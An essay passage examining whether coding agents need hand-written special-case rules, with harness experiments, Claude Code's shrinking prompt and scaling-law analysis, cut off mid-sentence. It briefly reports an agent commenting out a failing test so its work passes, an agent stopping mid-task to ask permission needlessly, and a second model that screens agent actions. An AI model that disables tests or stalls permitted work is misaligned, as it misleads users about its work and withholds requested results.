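A branch that checks whether the user has pressed a key counts as much as one that contains a specialist's knowledge, so a badly organised function in a photo editor could score just as high. XCON's 6,200 rules contained all of the program's knowledge about how to configure a computer. The equivalent in Claude Code would be rules about programming itself, such as "if a loop runs once too often, lower its limit by one", but Claude Code relies on the model for that knowledge.

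The leaked code does contain hand-written patterns elsewhere. Amplifying's *claude code hardcoded vendors* found a list of 489 tool names that determines whether a tool's output appears on screen as a short summary, and 36 rules for spotting passwords and access keys. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes code that appears to scan users' messages for signs of frustration.

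The list of tool names must be tedious to maintain, but it concerns screen layout, and a better programmer would not make it shorter. A careful company might well apply the password rules to its human programmers' work too. The frustration detector is the closest to what Marcus describes, because a language model could do the same job. Anthropic probably chose a simple text search because running it on every message takes almost no computation.

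### How much does Claude Code's own software add?

Marcus is right that Claude Code is a hybrid. Its ordinary code runs tests and searches files, and returns exact results even when the model's output is wrong. An experiment can measure how much this code contributes.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran two Chinese models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in four different harnesses. The 200 tasks came from ProgramBench, in which an agent can run an existing program but has to write its own version from scratch. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. Hu and colleagues built another, NanoHarness, by adding five common components to it. The other two were full products, Claude Code and its open-source competitor OpenCode. These were the average scores, out of 100:

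| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| NanoHarness | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

Claude Code raised the models' scores by about 8 to 9 points over a bare command line, and NanoHarness achieved about four fifths of that gain. Most of the gain therefore came from a few general parts rather than from the hundreds of thousands of other lines in Claude Code. Even with the bare command line, the models reached most of their full score.

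Results from changing the model while keeping the same harness are equally hard to reconcile with Marcus's account. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real bugs, the mini-SWE-agent harness solved 52.8 per cent of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 67.6 per cent with Claude 4 Opus. This gain required no new rules in the harness. It may have come from better training methods as well as from scale, so it doesn't show what made the model better.

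### Anthropic's shrinking prompt

A single leak shows how many rules there were at one moment, so it can't show whether the number falls as models improve. The best evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". One of the old rules was to "default to writing no comments" (notes in the code for human readers). The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom".

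Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who wrote the article, explains that older models often wrote incorrect comments. Anthropic knew the old rule was wrong for some users, who wanted detailed notes on complicated code, but accepted this as the lesser problem. The rule was an ability fix, since a good programmer would not have needed it.

Having many rules also led to conflicts between them. In transcripts from Anthropic's staff, Shihipar found single requests in which one instruction was to include appropriate documentation and another was to write no comments. The model could usually infer what the user meant, but doing so took more reasoning. XCON's maintainers had a similar problem with interfering rules.

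Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code, gives another example in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview with Willison (2026). The prompt used to include an instruction to always verify changes to a program's interface by running the program. She says this is sensible about 90 per cent of the time but wastes effort when a user only wants to replace one word. In guidance that Willison quotes, OpenAI says that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent in a sample of its internal coding tests, while using 41 to 66 per cent fewer tokens.

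These are developers' reports about their own products, and the companies have an interest in showing that their new models need little guidance. "No measurable loss" also depends on what the tests can measure. Anthropic originally gave such strong guidance to prevent disasters such as deleted files, which are rare. Suppose that removing a rule causes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 tasks. A team that runs 500 test tasks then has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it:

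$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

The 80 per cent figure also overstates how many rules disappeared. Anthropic moved its instructions on code review and verification into "skills", files that the model opens only when it needs them. Wu adds that only the most capable models get the short prompt and older ones keep the full version, so the company now maintains several prompts instead of one.

Some of the special-case work has moved into testing. Users complained, for example, that Claude Code told them to go to sleep, or stopped after two parts of a five-part task to ask whether it should continue. Wu's team ranks such complaints by priority and builds tests for them one at a time. If Anthropic trains against these tests, the corrections will end up in the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes a broader shift of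 this kind, in which developers train planning, checking and error recovery into the model.

An earlier comparison by an outsider suggests the same. In September 2025, Mikhail's *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compared the prompts of two versions of Claude Code, which he had captured while the program was running. The newer prompt, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, had 169 lines, down from 188. It dropped a ban on comments and the advice to study nearby code before making changes. Mikhail thinks Anthropic had trained these habits into the model, though he could only infer this. The ban seems to have returned later in a milder form, since Anthropic's 2026 article lists a similar rule among those it replaced, so a rule deleted for one model may still be needed for the next.

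### Removing parts of the harness

Anthropic has also described removing code. One of its engineers built a harness that turned a one-sentence request into a complete application. A planning agent expanded the request into a specification, a second agent wrote the program one feature at a time, and a third clicked through the application and reported faults.

The first version used Opus 4.5, so the engineer could drop the context resets that Sonnet 4.5 had needed. The remaining parts of the harness still made a large difference. When Opus 4.5 was asked for a tool for making video games, it produced a program by itself that seemed fine at first, but the game did not respond to the player's input. With the full harness, the character moved but soon reached a wall it could not get past. The run with the harness cost more than 20 times as much as the run without it.

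The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. Cutting it radically made the results worse, and he couldn't tell which of the removed parts had mattered, so he began removing one component at a time. When Opus 4.6 came out, he removed the division into features, and the model worked coherently for over two hours without it. He kept the planner because the model built a less complete program without it.

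The fault-finding agent had become a waste of money on work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably, but it still helped with harder work. In a music program, for instance, it found that the record button didn't record anything. Anthropic concludes that useful harness designs change as models improve but do not become fewer.

This account has no benchmark scores, and the engineer judged the results himself. Anthropic does give scores for a related feature called compaction, which has the model summarise an agent's working text when it gets too long and continue from the summary. With the same setup on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 per cent however much room it had for compaction. Opus 4.5 reached 68 per cent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 per cent. The better models benefited more from the same feature, perhaps because they were better at deciding what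 to keep.

### Turning every mistake into a rule

Many programmers who use these agents do the opposite. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, recommends a "ratchet", in which each mistake leads to a lasting change. Suppose an agent disables a failing test by commenting it out, and the programmer approves the work without noticing. Osmani would respond to this one kind of mistake with three fixes that a good engineer would not have needed. He would add a line about it to the project's standing instructions, write a script that searches every future change for disabled tests, and tell a reviewing agent to reject any change that contains one.

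His advice fits the claim that AI systems need many special-case fixes better than anything in Anthropic's reports does. He thinks every line of the instructions should trace back to a past failure or a firm outside requirement. But the list can't grow forever, because the model reads it every time and each new rule leaves less attention for the others. He cites one company that keeps its file under 60 lines. He also removes rules when a better model makes them unnecessary, and says that much of the code he wrote to stop agents finishing too early was useless within six months.

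The two practices also apply to different kinds of knowledge. Anthropic is deleting general advice on how to program, while Osmani's examples include rules such as never touching a certain folder, which even an excellent new employee would need to be told. Anthropic also tells its users to use most of their instructions to describe what is unusual about their own code. So as models improve, we should expect general rules to disappear faster than rules specific to one codebase.

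### Same model, different harness

The choice of harness can have a very large effect on a model's performance. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a study by Zhao and colleagues that ran three small coding models in six open-source harnesses. For one model, the share of bugs it repaired differed by up to 44 percentage points between harnesses. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a pre-registered study by Starace that found differences of up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks.

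A few rules can have a large effect. In *AutoLab*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents working but slow programs and several hours to improve them. They ran four models in three harnesses on 25 tasks, scoring each result from 0 for no improvement to 1. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in pi-mono, a lightweight harness, and 0.64 in a modified version of mini-SWE-agent.

The modified harness's prompt told the model to keep measuring and improving its work rather than submit its first success. Each Kimi attempt also cost about five times as much with this harness, $2.05 instead of $0.40. Much of the gain probably came from this persistence, because among all the models Xu and colleagues tested, those that kept revising their work did best. One general instruction of this kind can improve results on many tasks, so developers don't have to add another like it for each failure.

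Hu and colleagues looked more closely at individual components by adding each one to mini-SWE-agent separately. These are the changes in the ProgramBench score, in points:

| Component added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated tools for reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helper agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Automatic shortening of the working text | −4.9 | −3.9 |
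| All five components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

Planning lists and skills helped a little. General-purpose helper agents, with roles such as designer and tester, made results worse. The successful helpers had jobs suited to ProgramBench, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's.

This supports the view that reliability has to be built separately for each field. However, the helpers served 200 different programs, so they were specific to a kind of task rather than to a single failure. They also corrected both too much checking and too little. On one task, the agent with the bare harness tested the original program 133 times without finding what mattered, and its version passed 25 per cent of the tests. NanoHarness checked the original 43 times and passed 68 per cent. On another task, the bare agent checked the original only 3 times and passed 62 per cent, while NanoHarness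 checked it 45 times and passed 75 per cent.

Removing a component from a full harness could have a different effect from adding it alone, because the parts interact. Hu and colleagues found that shortening the text hurt both models when it was the only component added, but the complete NanoHarness, which included it, did better than any single component.

Explicit structure can sometimes replace ability. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other AI models wrote scaffolds, meaning code and prompts that divide a problem into steps, for the small model GPT-5.4-mini. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 49 to 76 per cent, and all 57 runs beat the original score. With the best scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini outperformed the larger GPT-5.4 without one on all four benchmarks. Marcus could fairly cite this as support. But the gains were less complete where the model writing the scaffold couldn't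 turn the reasoning into fixed steps, and there a scaffold based on human ideas still did better. Because AI models can write the scaffolds, such fixes may become much easier to produce even if they remain necessary.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found another limit when it compared automatically improved harnesses with the original harness running either a larger model or the same model with more thinking time. On a question-answering test and a test of using everyday apps, the improved harnesses matched or beat these alternatives overall, but not on the hardest problems. Some improved harnesses raised an agent's average score while making it worse at hard problems. A higher average can therefore come from a model doing more reliably what it could already do sometimes.

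### Do better models need less of a harness?

If a harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, it should add less as models improve. Hu and colleagues first checked this with published results from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many points each of three more elaborate harnesses gained over mini-SWE-agent. A better model leaves fewer failures to correct, so the gain in points could shrink even if a harness still fixes the same share of them. The brackets therefore show the share of remaining failures that each harness removed, calculated from the paper's figures.

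| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | +9.6 (20%) | +4.1 (12%) |
| OpenHands | +13.6 (29%) | +5.5 (16%) |
| "Tools" | +10.4 (22%) | +7.5 (21%) |

Two of the three harnesses became much less useful by either measure. The third removed about the same share of the remaining failures as before.

Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with five models from the Qwen family and five from DeepSeek. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of repairing bugs, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the strongest DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 34.3 per cent and mini-SWE-agent 33.7, a difference of two tasks. But a lead of 2.7 points is eight tasks out of 300, so part of the narrowing could be chance. The weakest DeepSeek model also gained little from OpenCode. They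 suggest that a model has to be good enough to use a complicated harness.

The pattern reversed on more open-ended work. When agents had to write whole programs, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. On a set of 54 varied tasks, it likewise helped only once models in each family reached a certain strength. Hu and colleagues think bug repair has a fairly fixed routine, which strong models can follow without help. They add that companies may have trained their models specifically on such tasks, in which case the harness lost its advantage because training had taught the models what it used to correct.

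Results from other fields are also mixed. In *AutoLab*, switching from the standard harness to a more persistent one raised the scores of two cheaper models by 0.13 and 0.20 but lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.03. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's rules of conduct in five harnesses. The choice of harness clearly affected DeepSeek V4 Flash but made no detectable difference to the newer V4.1 Flash. With 156 cases for each combination of model and harness, the evidence that the harness affects some models more than others was only suggestive.

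Harnesses might also remain useful because a model that can perform every step of a procedure may still be unable to carry out the whole procedure by itself. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) makes this argument theoretically and tests it on small models trained to match brackets and solve a box-pushing puzzle. A harness can call the model once for each step and combine the answers. A stronger model can take on larger steps, but some tasks may still be too large for it alone.

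Even a strong model can improve a lot from one general change to its harness. In another BrowseComp test, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter its tools' output before reading it. The model's accuracy rose from 45.3 to 61.6 per cent, eliminating about 30 per cent of its failures.

That is about the same share as OpenHands removed for the much weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though on a different test. But the change let the model choose what to read, instead of having the harness choose, and added no rules about particular searches.

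### Rules that set boundaries

Claude Code's prompt gained safety rules as it lost advice on programming. Version 1 told the model never to change the settings of git, the system that stores a project's history. In version 2.0, Mikhail found a longer list headed "Git Safety Protocol". It told the model not to run irreversible git commands unless the user had asked for them, and never to overwrite the main copy of a project by force. He thought these rules looked like responses to real incidents. Several are boundary rules, which a model would need even if it programmed perfectly.

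Other parts of a harness stay because they let people see and control what the model does. Anthropic's engineers removed Claude Code's special search tools because the model could search with ordinary commands, but they kept the editing tool so that the harness could recognise every file change and ask the user to approve it. If the model makes changes through the general command line, the harness receives only a string of text, which makes it harder to tell a harmless action from a dangerous one.

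Even here, models are taking over some of the work of enforcing the rules, but the user still has to say what is allowed. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026, uses a second model to judge each action against what the user has asked for. If the user says "push this to GitHub", the second model lets the agent upload the code, and if the user says "don't push", it blocks the same command. Wu says auto mode handles the main dangers far better than the average human reviewer, though she doesn't claim that it catches everything.

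## What do scaling laws say about the returns to scale?

Special-case fixes are hard to count, but researchers can measure quite precisely how much a model gains from more scale in pretraining. They train many models of different sizes, record the loss of each and fit a formula to the results. The best-known formulas all show diminishing returns, but they give very different impressions of how steeply the returns decline, partly because they don't measure quite the same thing.

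### How to fit a scaling law

The most widely used scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, which had from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss with this formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

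Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of text. The term with *N* is the extra loss from using a limited number of parameters, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of data. *A* and *B* set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

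To find the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues searched for the values that brought the predicted losses closest to the measured ones, using a method that gives little weight to a few odd training runs. They arrived at *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. They also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

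$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

so scaling up further could remove only about an eighth of the loss.

Training takes roughly 6*ND* calculations, which means that a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally. With the best split at every budget, the reducible loss follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to compute *C* raised to a fixed exponent:

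$$L - E \propto C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.34 + 0.28} \approx 0.154$$

### How much compute does it take to halve the loss?

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had fitted a simpler law with no floor:

$$L = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where *C_c* is a constant. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the disagreement to Kaplan's use of smaller models and a parameter count that left out the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, while the missing floor also lowered the exponent. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) adds that Kaplan's training schedule began too slowly for small models, which made them look less efficient than they were.

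If loss falls as a power law in compute with exponent *γ*, halving the loss takes 2^(1/*γ*) times as much compute. With Kaplan's exponent, this is 2^20, or about a million times. With Hoffmann's exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

Even that figure is probably too high. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, then fitted the formula again. Their exponents were 0.348 and 0.366, which lowers the figure from 90 to about 49. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) applies the formula to Hoffmann's experiments on a different collection of text and gets nearly the same answer as the refit.

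| Fit | Kind of loss | Exponent for compute | Fall per doubling of compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | total | 0.050 | 3.4% | about 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | reducible | 0.154 | 10% | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | reducible | 0.178 | 12% | about 49 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | reducible | 0.176 | 12% | about 51 times |

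For large models, Kaplan's law is the most optimistic, although it looks by far the most pessimistic. If a developer increases compute 49-fold from Chinchilla's level, the total loss falls by about 18 per cent under Kaplan's law. Under the refit, it falls from about 1.97 to 1.90, or 4 per cent, because compute can't reduce the loss below a floor of 1.82. Under the refit, therefore, no amount of compute could halve the total loss from there.

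### Ord's scaling paradox

Kaplan and colleagues plotted their results on logarithmic axes, where each step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. A power law then becomes a straight line:

$$\log L = \gamma \log C_c - \gamma \log C$$

The line looks like steady progress, but a straight line on these axes is itself a statement of diminishing returns. The reduction in loss from one more unit of compute is

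$$-\frac{dL}{dC} = \gamma\,\frac{L}{C}$$

After a tenfold increase in compute, another unit of compute reduces the loss by about one-eleventh as much as it did before. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their power laws imply diminishing returns.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks many people missed how poor the returns to scale are. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he notes that each graph stretches its axes so that the line runs from corner to corner. In Kaplan's graph for compute, the loss falls only from about 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. If both axes had the same scale, the line would be almost flat. Ord finds it paradoxical that AI progressed so impressively despite such poor returns. His explanation is that companies had enormous room to increase their spending, and that even a small technical improvement could be worth more than it cost.

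Ord is right about the shape of the curve. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours, he applied the millionfold figure to halving "the amount of this error that's remaining", which is correct only in a formula without a floor. He also thinks Hoffmann's results look even worse than Kaplan's, because the line for total loss flattens as compute grows. A floor flattens the line even if every doubling of compute removes the same share of the reducible loss.

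Halving the loss may not be the right unit of progress, because loss is a logarithm. A loss of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among *e*^6, or about 400, equally likely tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to about 20 tokens, so halving the loss from 6 to 3 reduces the number of equally likely choices by a factor of about 20.

### Small steps in loss and large steps in ability

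Kaplan and colleagues gave a reason to expect small reductions in loss to matter more than they seem to. If someone added a string of random tokens to every text, the average loss would rise because no model can predict them, but the models would be no worse at anything useful. The researchers suggested that a better measure would be how far a model's loss is above the lowest loss any model could reach, and that even a small decrease in this distance might make a model noticeably better.

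Averaging also hides improvements on the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in a hundred is decisive, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token there from 10 per cent to 90 per cent. The loss on that token falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.022. That is about 1 per cent of an average loss of 2, even though the model now usually gets the decisive token right.

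Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used the same amount of compute but had four times as many parameters and much less training data. Chinchilla's loss on 19 collections of text was typically about 4 per cent lower, but its error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, was nearly a fifth lower. It answered 67.5 per cent of the questions correctly, more than 7 points better than Gopher.

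The improvement was uneven. Chinchilla scored 67 per cent in conceptual physics, up from Gopher's 49, but only 32 per cent in college mathematics, down from 37. So a lower loss can bring a much larger gain in ability, but developers can't predict from the loss alone which abilities will improve. The gain from Gopher to Chinchilla came from a better balance between parameters and data, not from extra compute, so it is also an example of progress without more scale.

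### Do small exponents form a wall?

Coveney and Succi (2025) argue in *The wall confronting large language models* that scaling can never make language models reliable enough for science. Both work on computer simulation, where researchers routinely ask how much more computation a more accurate answer would take. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates an answer by random sampling, cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples, which scientists already consider a lot of computation.

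Coveney and Succi apply the same reasoning to Kaplan's laws. They use an exponent of 0.1, which they call generous because Kaplan's exponents for parameters, data and compute are all lower. A tenfold cut in error then takes

$$10^{1/0.1} = 10^{10}$$

times the resources. With Kaplan's exponent for compute, 0.05, it takes 10^20 times as much. They don't claim that progress has stopped. A literal wall, in their sense, would mean that extra resources made the results worse, and they call today's exponents "wall-free, for now". Their wall is one of cost.

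The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to reliability only under two assumptions. One is that loss can fall towards zero. A model with a loss of about 2 can't reach 0.2 because text is too unpredictable, and this unpredictability has little to do with reliability. A model that can't predict whether an author will write "big" or "large" has not made a mistake. Cutting reducible loss tenfold takes about 400,000 times the compute under Besiroglu's refit, which is still a huge increase but far smaller than 10^20 times.

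The other assumption is that loss is the same as error. Coveney and Succi admit that this is "not entirely correct", since a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often does no harm, but they think the difference would disappear in quantitative scientific work. The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher is evidence against their view, because the percentage fall in exam errors was several times the percentage fall in loss. It doesn't refute them, because a multiple-choice exam is a much easier test than the work they have in mind.

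They also limit their calculation to plain language models, without reasoning or tools, though they doubt agents built from such models will avoid the problem. But an agent that runs tests on its own code can discard a faulty version and write another, which reduces errors without changing the model's loss. Their argument is stronger for work that is hard to check.

Coveney and Succi also propose a cause for the small exponents. They show that a network can turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs that don't. In complex systems, extreme values are often more common in such outputs than under a bell curve, and averages then take far more data to estimate accurately. They suggest that the ability to learn therefore comes with uncertainty that is hard to reduce. This is a conjecture, since they never derive an exponent from it, and they concede that the functions modern networks use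 may limit the extreme values.

Their argument supports only a narrower claim, that reducing next-token loss by scale alone is an extremely expensive way to make a model more reliable.

### Why is the curve a power law?

Other researchers have tried to explain the exponents, and some of their theories make predictions that others can check.

One group of theories derives the power law from the long tail of rare patterns. Suppose a model has to learn many separate facts and patterns, and the *k*th most common one has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*a*). If the model learns the *K* most common ones, the total frequency of the rest is proportional to 1/*K*^*a*, as in the earlier calculation about rare situations. If the number of patterns a model can store is proportional to its number of parameters, the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, with exponent *a*. *On the origin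 of neural scaling laws* (2026) credits a 2021 paper by Hutter with an early theory of this kind, which covered only scaling with data.

This simple version also predicts the exponent for data, but the prediction is well below the refitted value. If a model needs a certain number of examples of a pattern to learn it, the exponent should be *a*/(1 + *a*), which is 0.25 if *a* is 0.34, Hoffmann's exponent for parameters. The refit gives 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported 0.28, which is fairly close to the prediction, but that match probably came from a fitting mistake.

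A more refined long-tail theory might still be right. It would support Marcus's view that rare cases cause diminishing returns, but not the claim that people must add fixes one at a time.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with distance, and how much less uncertain the next token becomes given more of the preceding text. Roughly, more training data lets a model detect fainter links over longer distances and so make better use of the preceding text. The theory has no adjustable numbers, and its predictions closely matched experiments with two kinds of model on two collections of text, simple children's stories and Wikipedia articles. This is much stronger support than fitting a curve afterwards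 would provide, although the collections are tiny compared with those used for commercial models and the theory covers only the effect of data.

A geometric theory says the network has to approximate a surface with *d* dimensions on which the data points lie. Halving the distance between neighbouring reference points takes 2^*d* times as many points, so a surface with many dimensions produces a small exponent. The theory is intuitive for images. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* examines networks that predict random walks, which are paths that move from point to point at random. These walks are sequences of separate tokens with no obvious underlying surface, so the theory doesn't seem to apply to them, and the same doubt applies to language.

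The theory of superposition concerns the model instead of the data. In Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, the starting point is that a language model represents many more features than its width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. The features have to overlap, and the interference adds a loss proportional to 1/width. The layers then reduce errors by averaging, so extra layers help in a similarly gradual way. Since the number of parameters grows as width squared times the number of layers, making a model both wider and deeper in proportion increases its parameters as the cube of its width. The loss from interference should then fall as

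$$N^{-1/3} \approx N^{-0.33}$$

which is close to both Hoffmann's 0.34 and the refit's 0.35.

More than one of these theories can be partly right, since the formula has separate terms for parameters and data. They don't imply that the exponents are permanent. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for models and training methods with larger exponents, and Ord thinks human learning shows that much more efficient methods are possible.

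### Beyond the measured range

A scaling formula can fit a set of training runs well and still predict larger runs poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests Hoffmann's formula by fitting it to the smaller training runs and using it to predict the larger ones. The formula described the full set of runs well, but it predicted poorly across a 50-fold gap in compute, which is about the increase needed to halve the reducible loss once. The errors grew as the gap widened.

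The field has made a costly mistake of this kind. Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their smaller models that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about the same factor, roughly three. They estimated that Gopher should have been a quarter of its size and trained on four times as much data.

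Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their laws would eventually contradict each other, because beyond a certain point the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though they thought the scale could be ten times smaller or larger. They conjectured that language models of this design might reach their best possible performance there. Two years later, training Chinchilla took about two thirds of the compute they had estimated for that point, and developers have since used far more.

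The exact floor is also uncertain. Besiroglu's estimate of 1.82 has a standard error of 0.03, which gives an ordinary margin of error of 0.06 either way. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 0.16 above that floor, so an error of 0.06 would change the estimate of how much is left to gain by more than a third. The formula itself could also be wrong. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents can depend on how researchers prepare the data, and that the power-law form may partly result from how they fit it.

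Commercial models often don't follow the recommended balance between size and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more data than Hoffmann's rule suggests because small models are cheaper to run. This results in a higher loss for the same training budget. Hoffmann's results assume that a model sees each piece of text only once, so they depend on the supply of new text.

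A scaling law also doesn't predict how much money it will take to reach a given loss. It measures compute in calculations, and better chips and software make each calculation cheaper. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, accepts that returns diminish but argues that the practical burden depends on the efficiency of hardware and software as well as on the amount of compute in the formula. If the cost of a calculation fell by half every two years, then after about 11 years a training run with 49 times the compute would cost the same as the original run did. A company that wanted the lower loss sooner would have to pay for most of the increase.

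## Has pretraining stopped paying off?

Scaling laws come from controlled experiments. It is harder to tell whether the largest commercial training runs have followed them, because companies have usually kept the losses of their main models secret. Since 2022, several well-known people have said that the gains from pretraining were ending, but outsiders could judge this only from finished products and leaked remarks. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models back to GPT-3.5, so we can now check those claims against figures from at least one company.

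### Marcus's wall

In March 2022, almost two years after GPT-3 came out, Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He pointed out that scaling laws are observed patterns that may stop holding, not laws of nature. He also thought that predicting words better was not the same as understanding them, and that models larger than GPT-3 were making little progress on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

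Marcus wrote in the essay that returns might already be diminishing, but he gave no date by which progress would stop and no test that the next models would fail. If the title meant that language models were about to stop improving, it was wrong within a year, because GPT-4 was much better at reasoning than GPT-3. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from May 2026, Marcus reads the essay more narrowly, as being about the limits of pure scaling, and he thinks much of the recent progress probably came from symbolic tools such as code interpreters and harnesses. New products can hardly refute the claim about pure scaling, since they all combine scale with better methods, so evidence about pretraining by itself is more useful.

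### The reports of November 2024

The Information reported in November 2024 on Orion, the model OpenAI was training to follow GPT-4. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected it to be significantly better than the last flagship model. Employees who had used Orion said it was better than GPT-4, but by far less than GPT-4 had been better than GPT-3. It might not beat earlier models at coding, and it could cost more to run. Employees and researchers partly blamed a shortage of good training text. OpenAI had added text written by older models, which made Orion resemble them.

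Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model had also fallen short of the company's hopes, and that Anthropic's largest model had improved by less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential believer in scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. By then he had founded a company with much less money than its competitors, so he stood to benefit if money mattered less. He also said that scaling "the right thing" mattered more than ever, so he was not rejecting scaling altogether.

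These accounts came largely from unnamed insiders, and they compared the new models with people's hopes. A smooth scaling law with diminishing returns could have produced the same disappointment without any break in the trend. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took almost 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, while Karpathy later put Orion's compute at about ten times GPT-4's. If all three models had followed the refitted Chinchilla law, going from GPT-4 to Orion would have reduced the loss by less than a third as much as going from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

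### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Karpathy, who had early access, found it a little better at everything in ways that were hard to point to. Smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and withdrew it from its developer service within five months. Lee (2025), in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn't call it that*, thought GPT-4.5 showed both the power and the limits of pretrained models.

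OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were disappointed with that too. However, Epoch AI estimated that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that it could gain more at that point by putting a smaller model through more reinforcement learning. GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence about what a larger pretraining run would have achieved. It does suggest that OpenAI had a better use for additional money than more pretraining, but more pretraining could still have improved its models. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again.

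Sceptics also cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. Of 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But a researcher who expected every larger model to be better could have given the same answer, because the question was about reaching AGI. Most respondents were academics, who had no access to AI companies' training-loss data.

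### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published those losses to persuade AI companies to agree on limits to development. The Hindustan Times describes his dataset as a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code, which means OpenAI tests every model on the same programs and doesn't train on them.

The score is the ordinary loss on those programs. If the dataset has *n* tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each of them, then

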